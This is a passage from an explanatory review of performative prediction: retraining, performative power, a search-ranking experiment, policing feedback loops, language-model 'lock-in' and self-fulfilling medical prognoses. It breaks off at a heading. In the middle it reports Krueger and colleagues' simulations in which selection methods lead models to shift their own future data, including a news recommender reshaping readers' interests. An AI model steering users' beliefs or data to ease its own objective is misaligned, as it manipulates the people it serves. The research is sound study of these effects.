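Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a more efficient method by Jagadeesan and colleagues. After each deployment, the developer sees the whole distribution of cases, so she can calculate the loss that any other model would have on these people. Only their reaction to the other model is unknown, and the sensitivity ε limits how large it can be. With the stable model in place, a model with *t* = 0.5 would have a loss of −0.54 on current viewers. Their reaction could change this by at most 0.10, so the loss could not fall below −0.65. The service already has a loss of −0.89, so it can rule this model out without deploying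 it. For *t* = 2, the loss could be anywhere from −1 to −0.33, so that model is still worth testing.

She can also estimate the distribution map. The relationship in the example is a straight line, so she could calculate the optimum from the average taste observed at just *t* = 0 and *t* = 1. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* classifies problems by how much the developer knows about the map. If she knows it well enough to simulate people's reactions, she can do all the retraining before deploying anything.

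But errors in the estimate can increase the loss. If the service estimated viewers' reaction at 0.30 instead of 0.25, it would choose *t* = 2.5 and get a loss of −0.94, which is still better than the stable model's. If it estimated 0.35, it would choose *t* = 3.33 and get −0.56, which is worse than if it had kept retraining and ignored viewers' reactions.

### Populations with memory and competing models

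The basic framework assumes that people have no memory. If the service deploys the same model twice, it gets the same distribution both times, whatever it deployed in between. Brown and colleagues (2022) removed this assumption by letting the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on the model. They proved that retraining still converges under a broader version of the sensitivity condition.

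Suppose viewers' taste moves only halfway to its new level before each retraining. Starting from 0, the service's models are then 1, 1.125 and about 1.20, compared with 1, 1.25 and 1.3125 if taste moved all the way. The slower sequence still approaches 4/3, but a short trial would capture only half of the first change in taste.

People also respond to more than one company's models. Narang and colleagues (2023) showed that, under suitable conditions, competitors who retrain at the same time converge to a stable combination of models. Suppose two streaming services share the same viewers and each raises average taste by 0.25*t*. If both retrain, their models and the average taste approach 2, whereas with a single service they would approach 4/3. With four such services, retraining would never settle, even though each service would meet the theorem's condition on its own.

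In other extensions, people's reactions depend on the model's past performance. Góis and colleagues (2024), whose work Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey also covers, studied what happens when people lose trust in a model after inaccurate predictions, which changes how strongly they react to later ones.

### Separating a prediction's effect in past data

Most institutions cannot experiment freely on the public, but they have records. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) asked when such records can be used to estimate how a prediction affected the outcome it predicted. This requires working out what would have happened to a person with the same recorded facts if the model had made a different prediction about her.

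The effect of a prediction is hard to separate from the effect of the facts it is based on, because a model normally gives people with the same facts the same prediction. Suppose a bank's model always sets the predicted risk equal to a measure of debt, and the default rate turns out to equal that measure as well. Debt may cause all of the defaults, or it may account for 70% of the rate while the prediction, through the interest rate, accounts for the other 30%. The records fit both explanations equally well, however many loans they contain. But if the bank halved its predictions, defaults would stay the same under the first explanation and fall by 15% under the second.

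Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the records can settle the matter:

- **The predictions contain some randomness.** People with the same facts then receive different predictions, and their outcomes can be compared. Some institutions already add noise to protect privacy. The comparison works only for predictions within the range that the noise covers, and few regulators would let a bank vary interest rates at random.
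- **The model is more complicated than the process it predicts.** If debt affects defaults along a straight line but the model's predictions follow a curve, any matching curve in the defaults must have come from the predictions. This requires the analyst to know that the direct relationship is simpler, and that the two effects add together.
- **The predictions are labels.** A comparison at the threshold, like the one in the Wisconsin study, can then separate the label's effect from that of people's facts. Without the further assumption that the effects add together, the answer holds only for cases near the threshold.

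All three work only if the institution kept its predictions. If it kept only facts about people and their outcomes, a model trained on those records will be wrong once the institution uses a different model. With squared error, the extra loss is the square of the effect's strength multiplied by the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. If outcomes move by 0.3 for each unit of prediction, and the models' predictions typically differ by 0.2, the new forecasts will typically be off by another 0.06.

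The researchers tested these ideas on income data from the American census, adding simulated reactions to the predictions so that they knew the true effects. In each of the three favourable situations, a model that used the old predictions as an input forecast the effects of a new model about as well as one trained directly on the new data. When the old predictions were an exact function of the data about each person, including them made the forecasts worse than leaving them out, because the model attributed everything to the prediction.

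The method also assumes that people don't alter the facts recorded about them and that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else. The second assumption could easily fail in a school, where a high-risk label might give one pupil the last place with a tutor, leaving another without one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using such estimates for small updates to a model, because the further a new model departs from the old one, the more the conclusions depend on untested assumptions.

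### Learning from people who have already reacted

Institutions often try a model on some people before they use it on everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied what institutions can learn from such a trial when the people in it react to the predictions. In one example, a navigation company tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco and then releases it across the Bay Area.

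Their results put an upper limit on how much worse a model can do in the population than in the sample. The limit grows with the share of people in the sample whose data changed after the predictions. In the worst case, the drivers in San Francisco do what the model predicts while everyone else does the opposite. The model would then look nearly perfect in the company's trial but do poorly after release. Rodemann and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between changing people and learning from them.

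They illustrated the limit with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one change in their records 14 days later. Treating these changes as reactions to predicted unemployment, they calculated with 95% confidence that a model's loss in the population would exceed its loss in the sample by at most 0.30. Ordinary sampling error accounted for 0.01 of this and people's reactions for 0.29. The loss is logarithmic, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.69, so a margin of 0.30 is too wide to reassure a job centre. The example is only an illustration because applying the limit in practice would require records of past predictions, which are seldom available.

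A second calculation simulated sending between 1% and 50% of 41,585 job seekers to training that always worked. The upper limit on the model's errors rose as more people received training. This weakens the guarantee but does not mean that the model's actual errors must grow.

The paper's advice on retraining seems to contradict the 2020 theorem, but the two are compatible because they describe different situations. In the 2020 theorem, developers retrain on the same population that will receive the model. In the trial, they retrain repeatedly on one sample that keeps reacting, so each round fits the model more closely to people who have already changed, while the wider population has not. In that case, the first model has the strongest guarantee for the wider population, though the later data are still useful for estimating how many people react.

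### Optimisation problem or social process

Two surveys describe the state of the field at the start of 2026. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* treats it mainly as a mathematical subject and separates methods for learning about the distribution map from methods for finding stable or optimal models. Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works and gave more attention to institutions. They propose that an organisation rate how strongly its predictions affect people and how serious the consequences are, then use both ratings to decide how much technical or human intervention it needs.

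The philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes two competing views of what forecasters should do when people react to their predictions. On the "mitigation" view, forecasters should correct for these reactions. On the "appraisal" view, they may welcome reactions that do good. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory. Mitigation can remove the benefits, as it would if schools tried to stop their warnings from helping pupils. Under appraisal, forecasters' values can shape their models so much that people stop believing them.

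De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, argue that performativity is a permanent condition of using models in institutions, and they object to the mathematical approach because it treats performativity as a technical problem to solve. When a prosecutor's office uses scores to prioritise cases, for example, the scores affect which witnesses it interviews and therefore which cases become strong. The office, its staff and its cases all keep changing, and the best model changes with them. De Unánue and Sobrino want institutions to keep monitoring and revising their systems, ask whether each one does better than current practice, and leave the choice of goals to the people affected.

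This objection applies to the theory where it assumes a fixed distribution map. A new competitor, a recession or a closed school can change how people react, so a model that was stable last year may no longer be. There is also little evidence that the map behaves as assumed. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues used real applicants' records in their credit-scoring simulation, but an equation determined how the applicants responded. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also simulated the reactions in their census tests. Such tests can confirm the mathematics but can't show how strongly real people react.

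The theory's defenders can reply that it isn't a recommendation to seek the optimal model. Its definitions let us state exactly what an operator gains by changing people, which is useful to anyone who wants to prevent it. The definitions can even support De Unánue and Sobrino's preference for "good enough" models, because the streaming service gets eight ninths of the largest possible profit from the stable model without pushing viewers' taste any higher. The choice of loss function is still a choice about goals and can't be derived from a theorem.

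Another objection is that the distribution map goes directly from a model's parameters to the data, leaving out what readers believe. The service's viewers may watch more dramas because they trust its recommendations, or because it has made everything else hard to find. If average taste is 1 + 0.25*t* in both cases, they are identical under the theory. But a warning about the recommendations might help viewers who trust them and would do nothing for viewers who can't easily find anything else.

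Hardt and Mendler-Dünner regard this simplicity as a virtue. Because the theory assumes no particular mechanism, its results hold whether a model works through belief, price or habit. Researchers can still add belief where it matters, as Góis and colleagues did with trust. In the simplest case, readers move their beliefs a fixed share of the way toward a prediction, and the outcome then changes in proportion to their belief. The sensitivity is that share multiplied by the change in outcome per unit of belief. A sensitivity of 0.25 could come from readers who move a third of the way and change their behaviour by 0.75 per unit of belief, or from readers who accept the prediction completely but change their behaviour by only 0.25 per unit.

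This would connect the theory to experiments on how people use advice, but those experiments suggest that a single number is too simple. In the age-guessing experiment, how much people changed their guesses depended on what they already believed, which the distribution map does not include.

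## Steering users and retraining on the result

The streaming service in the previous section could change its viewers' taste by recommending more dramas, but the size of that effect was made up. For real companies, researchers have to measure the effect, and they first needed to define what to measure.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in its users' data by any action open to it:

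$$P = \sup_{f}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[d\left(z_i,\, z_i^{f}\right)\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of users, and *f* is any action the firm could take, such as deploying a different model. *z* with the subscript *i* is one user's current data, and adding the superscript *f* gives what her data would be if the firm took that action. The function *d* measures the difference between the two, and "sup" means the largest average difference over all such actions.

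Suppose the streaming service uses its stable model, *t* = 4/3, and could choose any *t* from 0 to 2. It could change average taste most by recommending no dramas, which would lower the average from 4/3 to 1. Its performative power is therefore one third. An investigator could get a different figure by studying other people or other data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, for example, suggest measuring how a change in a ranking algorithm affects the wellbeing of the people who make videos.

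Hardt and colleagues prove that the most a firm can gain from steering its users is proportional to its performative power, so a firm with none can do no better than fit its model to people as they are.

Competition reduces each firm's power. Suppose several streaming services divide equally the viewers and the influence that a single service had. If each chooses the *t* that is best for itself, two services choose 1.6 each and ten choose about 1.38, compared with 2 for a single service. As the number of services grows, *t* approaches 4/3, the value that ordinary retraining would reach. If the services colluded, they would all choose 2.

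Alternatives outside the market also limit a firm's power. A video maker who would earn $100 from a platform's recommendation and $70 elsewhere will spend at most $30 on changing her videos to suit the platform's algorithm. Personalisation increases a firm's power because the firm can then get each person to change her behaviour as much as she is willing to.

### Moving a search result down the page

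In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much a search engine can redirect its users. They built a browser extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them. Each time one of the 85 participants searched, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. The changes took about 40 milliseconds, and people who tested the extension beforehand gave no sign of noticing them. After removing unreliable data, the researchers had 45,625 clicks from five months of everyday searching, almost all of them on Google.

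The first ordinary result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second. The table shows how much of its click share the first result lost under each change, as a fraction of what it started with. The extension could only hide or reorder existing items, so the researchers inferred the effect of adding a box from the effect of hiding one.

| Change | Clicks lost by the first result |
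|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 44% |
| Moved down two places | More than 50% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added | 44% |
| Shopping box added and result moved down one place | 53% |
| Advertisements and box added and result moved down one place | 66% |

The last four figures are less certain than the first two because they cover only searches where Google showed a shopping box, about 3% of the total. The participants were also people the researchers had contacted personally. However, the European Commission had found a similar effect in Britain when a result moved down two places.

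The Commission's finding came from its case against Google, which it fined €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service over rivals. To show how an investigator might use the new results, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a rival that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those while it is among the top two results. They take the 66% loss for the first position, reduce it by a fifth to allow for the second, and conclude that Google could redirect about 30% of the rival's visitors. This estimate, which they call conservative, depends on the assumed 70% and on the largest loss in the table. Using the 44% loss from a one-place move instead gives about 20%.

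Whichever result the extension placed first received the most clicks. A company that evaluated its search engine's ranking only by clicks could therefore find evidence for several different rankings. Relevance still affected clicks, as Google's usual first result received more clicks in the top position than the usual second or third result did when moved there.

Hardt and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Narayanan and Kalyanam, in which moving an advertisement from the second position to the first raised clicks by 0.0048 per display, or 21%. These experiments measured changes in what people clicked, which are much weaker than changes in their beliefs or tastes. Performative power also doesn't measure harm, since a search engine can use it to help users, for example by moving a fraudulent shop to the second page.

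### Predicted ratings and lasting tastes

Showing users a predicted rating may change the rating they later give. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) altered the predicted ratings that people saw and found that people's own ratings changed as well. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen.

Anchoring can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would give a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction. The service predicts 4, she moves a third of the way toward it, and she enters 3.33. The service records an error of 0.67 stars, although its prediction was 1 star too high. If it then predicts 3.33 for similar viewers, they will enter about 3.11, so retraining gradually corrects the mistake. Until it is corrected, the recorded error is a third smaller than the true error. The service could avoid this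 by asking some viewers for a rating before showing them a prediction.

A viewer's rating can change without her taste changing. She may have enjoyed the film more because she expected to, or she may have chosen a higher number without enjoying it more. What she watches next month would be better evidence of her taste, but the recommender influences that too.

Researchers have looked for lasting changes mainly in political opinions. The worry is that recommenders trap people in "echo chambers" by repeatedly showing them views they already hold. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites randomised trials, observational studies and simulations that found such effects, including simulations by Carroll and colleagues (2022), as well as studies that found the opposite. It cites work by Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) on both sides. Systematic reviews have not reached a definite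 conclusion.

Simulations are more useful for comparing recommenders than for measuring such effects, because researchers can hold people's responses fixed and change only how the recommender learns.

### Influence that nobody asked for

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses simulations to study "auto-induced distributional shift", a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. A news recommender, for example, could change which topics interest its readers or cause some kinds of reader to leave. Either change can raise the recommender's accuracy if it makes clicks easier to predict.

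An incentive to cause such a shift exists whenever the shift would improve the algorithm's score. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive "hidden" when the algorithm learns as if the incentive weren't there. They asked whether changing the training method could expose a hidden incentive without changing the algorithm's stated goal.

In the simplest test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a model that always predicts 0 for both has an average squared loss of 2 per round. A model that always predicts 0 for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second has a loss of about 1.25, because its predictions for the second number are slightly worse but its predictions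 for the first are perfect.

A model doesn't learn this trick through ordinary training, because training adjusts each prediction to reduce the loss in the current round, where predicting 0 always gives a lower loss than predicting 0.5.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A copy that happens to predict more than 0.5 makes its own later rounds easier, so it scores well and gets copied. With large populations, predicting above 0.5 often spread, even though each copy still learned only from its current loss.

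#### A game against one's past self

The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. The researchers set the program to maximise only its score in the current round, so it should never have cooperated. Under ordinary training it almost never did, but population-based training again often produced cooperation. Larger populations and more frequent copying made this more likely.

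One reason is that the copying step rewards results over a longer period than the program's own learning does. But some programs cooperated even when copying took place after every round. A program that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so the score used for copying includes the reward for that earlier move.

The same correlation can mislead a program without any copying. The researchers tested Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each move from experience. In three of five runs, the program continued to cooperate 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so its experience was mostly of cooperating after cooperating, which scores 0, and defecting after defecting, which scores −0.5. It therefore estimated that cooperation was about as good as defection, although switching to defection would have gained half a point in any round.

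#### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing a reader an article on some topic always increased her interest in that topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. These extra changes appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

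The simulation shows that developers can increase a model's influence on people by changing how they select models, without rewarding influence or even mentioning it. The researchers built the shift in readers into the simulation, so it isn't evidence that real news services change their readers.

A company could do the same by hand. If engineers test ten versions of a recommender for a month and keep the one with the most clicks at the end, they may select a version that made its users click more, even if none was trained to do so. Hardt and colleagues therefore count such trials as one way a firm can optimise a model for the data it will produce.

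Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy, "context swapping", which moves each copy to a different simulated environment after every round, so a copy that makes the next round easier helps a competing copy. This largely worked in the two simple tests, though with ten copies and copying after every round, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. It did not work well in the news simulation. Using it on real people would also require separate groups of users who don't influence one another.

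### When only the record changes

Retraining can lead a model further from the truth even if nobody outside the organisation changes their behaviour. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but past records show 11 incidents in the first and 10 in the second. Each day the police send their one patrol to the district with the higher count, and they record only the crimes the patrol finds. If it finds one crime a day, the records show 111 and 10 after a hundred days. The first district's share of recorded crime has risen from 52% to 92%, while its share of actual crime is still 50%.

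*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reports that Lum and Isaac (2016) found a similar loop when they simulated drug policing in Oakland, California. They used historical police records, estimates of drug use from public health data, and PredPol, a commercial program that sends officers each day to the areas with the highest predicted crime. When they updated the data with crimes the simulated patrols discovered, PredPol's predictions moved far from the estimated drug use, and it repeatedly sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods.

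Patrolling both districts doesn't necessarily prevent the loop. Ensign and colleagues analysed a police force that chooses a district at random each day, with probability proportional to the district's recorded crimes. They compared this to drawing a ball from an urn, where each district has its own colour, and adding another ball of the same colour whenever the patrol finds a crime.

If the districts have equal crime, the first district's share of the records settles at a level that depends on the starting counts and early luck. Starting from 11 and 10, the final share averages 52% with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. It could easily end at 40% or 65%, and further patrolling would not reveal that the districts have equal crime.

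Even a slight difference between the districts makes the result worse. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, almost all patrols eventually go to the second district, although it has only 52% of the crime.

Residents' reports reduce the problem, because they arrive whether or not a patrol is there. The table applies Ensign and colleagues' formula to the same two districts, assuming residents report crime at its true rate. The district with less crime should get 47.6% of patrols.

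| Weight on residents' reports | Weight on patrols' discoveries | Patrols sent to the district with less crime |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 99% | 9% |
| 5% | 95% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 46.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 47.6% |

With equal weights, the error is barely noticeable here, but it grows when crime rates differ more. If the rates are 10% and 20%, the first district should get 33% of patrols but gets 27%. Reports are also less helpful for offences such as drug dealing, because often nobody involved wants to call the police.

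#### Correcting the record

Ensign and colleagues propose changing the data that goes into the policing software, so that a police force can keep the software. One way is to give less weight to crimes found in places that patrols visit often. Suppose a patrol spends 800 days in one district and 200 in another, and has a 10% chance of finding a crime on any day in either. It will record about 80 crimes in the first and 20 in the second. Dividing each count by the district's share of patrols (0.8 and 0.2) gives about 100 for both, correctly showing equal crime.

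This correction needs some patrols in every district. It can't help in the example with records of 11 and 10, because the second district never gets a patrol and so has no new data to reweight. If a district gets very few patrols, each discovery there is weighted so heavily that one day with unusually many discoveries can distort the estimate.

Reweighting also assumes that a patrol finds crime at the same rate as it occurs. Ensign and colleagues adopt this assumption to give the software a favourable test, but say there are many reasons to doubt it. If officers stop and search more people in one district, they will find more crime there per visit, and dividing by the number of visits won't remove the difference. The correction ignores any crime that patrols prevent. If patrols do prevent some, they change people's behaviour as well as the record, and the counts alone can't separate the two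 effects.

### Language models that learn from their users

Language models may create a loop that changes both people's views and the data used to train later models. Developers train the models partly on what people write and which answers people prefer, and those people may have formed their views by talking to earlier models. Some researchers call this mutual influence "human–AI coevolution". Glickman and Sharot's laboratory experiments showed one pass through such a loop, in which a network learned from people and then influenced new people.

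Qiu and colleagues propose that repeatedly steering users and retraining on the result will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change. They call this the "lock-in hypothesis". Recommenders usually adapt to each person, but most language models learn from all their users together, so they could create one large echo chamber instead of many small ones.

#### A threshold for trust

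In one mathematical model, a group of people and one AI all estimate the same unknown number. They all keep making new measurements, which are right on average but contain random errors. The AI combines people's estimates with its own measurements, and people combine the AI's estimate with theirs. Nobody accounts for the AI's estimate already including what people told it, so people count the same evidence again each time the AI passes it back to them.

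Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means full trust. With *N* − 1 people, the group fails to reach the truth if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

The left side is the factor that multiplies the influence of old evidence on each trip from people to the AI and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4, so the influence of early measurements quadruples each time and new ones can't outweigh them. With both weights at 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so old evidence fades and the group eventually finds the right answer.

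A population of millions would not necessarily meet the condition. For 100 people, the weights need to be only slightly above 0.1, but the researchers note that people may trust each source less when the group is larger.

The theorem also doesn't specify how wrong the group will be. In the model's example with weights of 0.2, the final error is typically only about 7% of the random error in one person's single measurement, because even the early evidence comes from many people. The group becomes far too confident in an answer that is nearly right. Lock-in would do more damage if people shared a bias from the start, since their errors would not cancel out.

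#### One hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues then used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an "authority" that read everyone's opinions and reported a summary back to them. Over 200 rounds, the simulated people came to agree on all four topics and moved to extreme positions, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, the average opinion rose from near 0.5 to about 0.9.

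The agreement is unsurprising, because the researchers told the simulated people to consult and trust the authority and gave them no other source of information. The extreme positions are harder to explain by feedback alone, because averaging opinions around 0.5 should produce 0.5. Biases in the language model may have moved the group. The researchers would like future simulations to include new evidence from the outside world.

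#### A year of real conversations

For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website. They arranged concepts from these conversations in a tree, with specific ideas grouped under broader ones, and measured the typical distance between two randomly chosen concepts. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

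Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The hypothesis got more support from a second test, which checked whether the trend turned downward when the website switched to a newer version of a model. The trend turned downward at all three switches the researchers could study. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other differences, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of diversity after a switch, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07).

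The researchers describe this as early evidence and say they don't know why diversity fell at the switches to new versions. A new version may be better at some tasks, so people would use it for those tasks more often. The diversity of topics people ask about is also a poor measure of the diversity of their beliefs, since two people can ask about the same election and hold opposite views. The data also don't show that the new versions had learned from users' changed opinions, which a feedback loop would require.

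Companies that run chatbots could test this better than outsiders can, by randomly assigning users to the new or old version and asking both groups about their beliefs over several months. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run a smaller version of this test with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, much as the search experiment altered the order of results.

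## Why a model can stay accurate while doing harm

Hospitals usually check a deployed model by comparing its predictions with what happens afterwards. This comparison can't show why a prediction came true. If a model predicted that a patient would die and she did, her disease may have been untreatable, or her doctors may have stopped treating it.

### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer patients. The hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest, for whom the side effects seem easier to justify. Researchers train a model on past records to predict six-month survival from how fast a patient's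 tumour is growing.

The hospital stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours because they tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital now refuses treatment to the patients who would gain most from it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When the hospital gave everyone radiotherapy, 60 of the patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 of those with fast-growing tumours survived for six months. Without radiotherapy, only 30 of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive that long.

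The model's AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with a tie counting as half. Under the old policy there were 110 survivors and 90 deaths, so there are 110 × 90 = 9,900 pairs. The model ranks a pair correctly if the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the patient who died had a fast-growing one. There are 60 × 50 = 3,000 such pairs.

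| Policy | Survivors (slow, fast) | Correct pairs | Wrong pairs | Ties | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60, 50 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 4,900 | 0.55 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60, 30 | 4,200 | 1,200 | 4,500 | 0.65 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model looks better than it did before.

### Reading harm from a change in AUC

The radiotherapy model is both self-fulfilling and harmful, as the paper defines those terms. A model is self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. It is harmful to a group of patients if their expected outcome is worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one.

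The paper derives its results for a simplified setting. The model uses a single yes-or-no fact about each patient, and doctors treat everyone whose prediction is above a threshold. Before deployment, they treated either everyone or no one. After deployment, they treat only one of the two groups defined by that fact, and the mix of patients stays the same.

In this setting only one group's treatment changes, so any change in AUC must come from that group. If the model predicts a good outcome, such as survival, and the treatment helps both groups, the AUC can't fall. A hospital that used to treat everyone takes a helpful treatment away from patients with a poor outlook, who then do worse. A hospital that used to treat no one gives the treatment to patients with a good outlook, who then do better. Both changes widen the gap in outcomes between the groups, even though the first harms patients.

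If the model predicts a bad outcome, such as a heart attack, and doctors treat the patients at highest risk, a treatment that helps both groups lowers the AUC. The table lists all the combinations.

| Patients treated under the model | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the best outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with the best outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
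| Those at highest risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at highest risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

These results hold however well the model ranked patients in the historical data, so a high AUC in a validation study is not evidence that using the model will help anyone.

The researchers also simulated many combinations of risk and treatment effect. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even when the treatment effect was moderate and similar in both groups, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1. They also appeared when the treatment helped one group and hurt the other, a case for which the paper has no general proof. These results show that such models can arise under ordinary conditions, but we can't tell from simulated patients how often they do.

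Few hospitals fit the table's assumptions. Doctors usually treat some patients and not others before a model arrives, and most models use many facts. Partly for these reasons, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using the table only to review a model that a hospital has already deployed without a proper trial.

### What calibration adds

A calibration check would have exposed the harm in the radiotherapy example. A model calibrated on the old records gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of survival, but only 30% of them now survive.

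More generally, the paper proves that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then for each group either the treatment didn't change or the change had no effect on survival. Calibration on the historical data means that the model's prediction for each group equals that group's survival rate under the old policy. Calibration after deployment means that the same prediction equals the survival rate under the new policy, so the two rates must be equal. The paper concludes that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

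That conclusion is too strong if the treatment has drawbacks that the predicted outcome doesn't include. If the hospital had stopped giving radiotherapy to patients who gained nothing from it, survival would have stayed the same and the model would have remained calibrated, but those patients would have avoided the side effects. The proof also depends on the simple setting. In a model that uses many facts, a new policy could help some patients with a given score and harm others with the same score, and their average outcome might not change.

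After retraining, a calibration check may no longer reveal the harm. A model trained on the new records gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 30% chance of survival. The hospital continues to refuse them radiotherapy, 30% survive, and the model is calibrated again. The 30% forecast is a fixed point, like the bank forecasts described earlier, and the new records don't show that 50% of these patients used to survive.

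### When falling accuracy is good news

A useful model can look as if it is failing. Suppose that 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients used to have heart attacks. Doctors start giving the high-risk group a preventive drug, and its heart attacks fall to 15. The model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56, and its predictions for this group are now twice the actual rate. If the drug had cut the number to 10, the AUC would be 0.50, no better than guessing. If a hospital dropped the model for this reason and stopped prescribing the drug, heart attacks in the high-risk group would rise again.

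*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure does not drop, and the warning looks like a false alarm. The paper recommends recording how often clinicians act on such warnings. Falling accuracy could mean that the treatment is working if they usually act, but a fault in the model is a more likely explanation if they rarely do.

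According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the American and European medicines regulators recommend monitoring models after approval, but mostly by their predictive performance. Regulators have so far paid less attention to why a model's predictions are accurate.

### A dropout score that ranked pupils well

Evidence that a model is accurate can be much stronger than evidence that it helps, as Wisconsin's dropout prediction system shows. After nearly a decade of data, the system was clearly good at ranking pupils by risk, but Perdomo and colleagues' estimate of the effect of a high-risk label on graduation was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

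The AUC would not have settled the question. Suppose that 11% of pupils are labelled high-risk, that 65% of them would graduate without help, and that 93% of other pupils graduate. If help raises the high-risk pupils' graduation rate to 70%, the AUC of the label falls from 0.65 to 0.63. Ordinary variation between one year's pupils and the next could easily hide a change of that size, even though 5 more graduates per 100 high-risk pupils would be a valuable result.

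The system's poor calibration also doesn't show whether it is helping students, because scores can fall below actual graduation rates either when the help works or when the model is badly fitted.

### Forecasts of death in intensive care

A poor prognosis can do the most harm when it leads doctors to withhold or withdraw life support. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that refuses ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a 9% chance to a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses ECMO to her and others like her, and they die. After being retrained on these deaths, the model gives such patients a 0% chance. ECMO may meanwhile improve enough to save some of them, but the hospital won't find out because it no longer tries the treatment on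 them.

This example is hypothetical, but doctors do often withdraw life support based on a prognosis, especially when a patient remains in a coma after a cardiac arrest. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication*, a study of a blood test for brain damage, covers 321 people who entered intensive care after an arrest outside hospital. Doctors withdrew life support from 69 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 68 of the 69 died in hospital.

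Those deaths do not show that the prognoses were wrong. In *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, Mertens (2024) distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. When a patient dies today without a ventilator, the prophecy is operative if she would have died next week on one, and transformative if she would have recovered. The hospital's records look the same in both cases, so doctors cannot tell from them when they have made a mistake.

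#### How many might have recovered?

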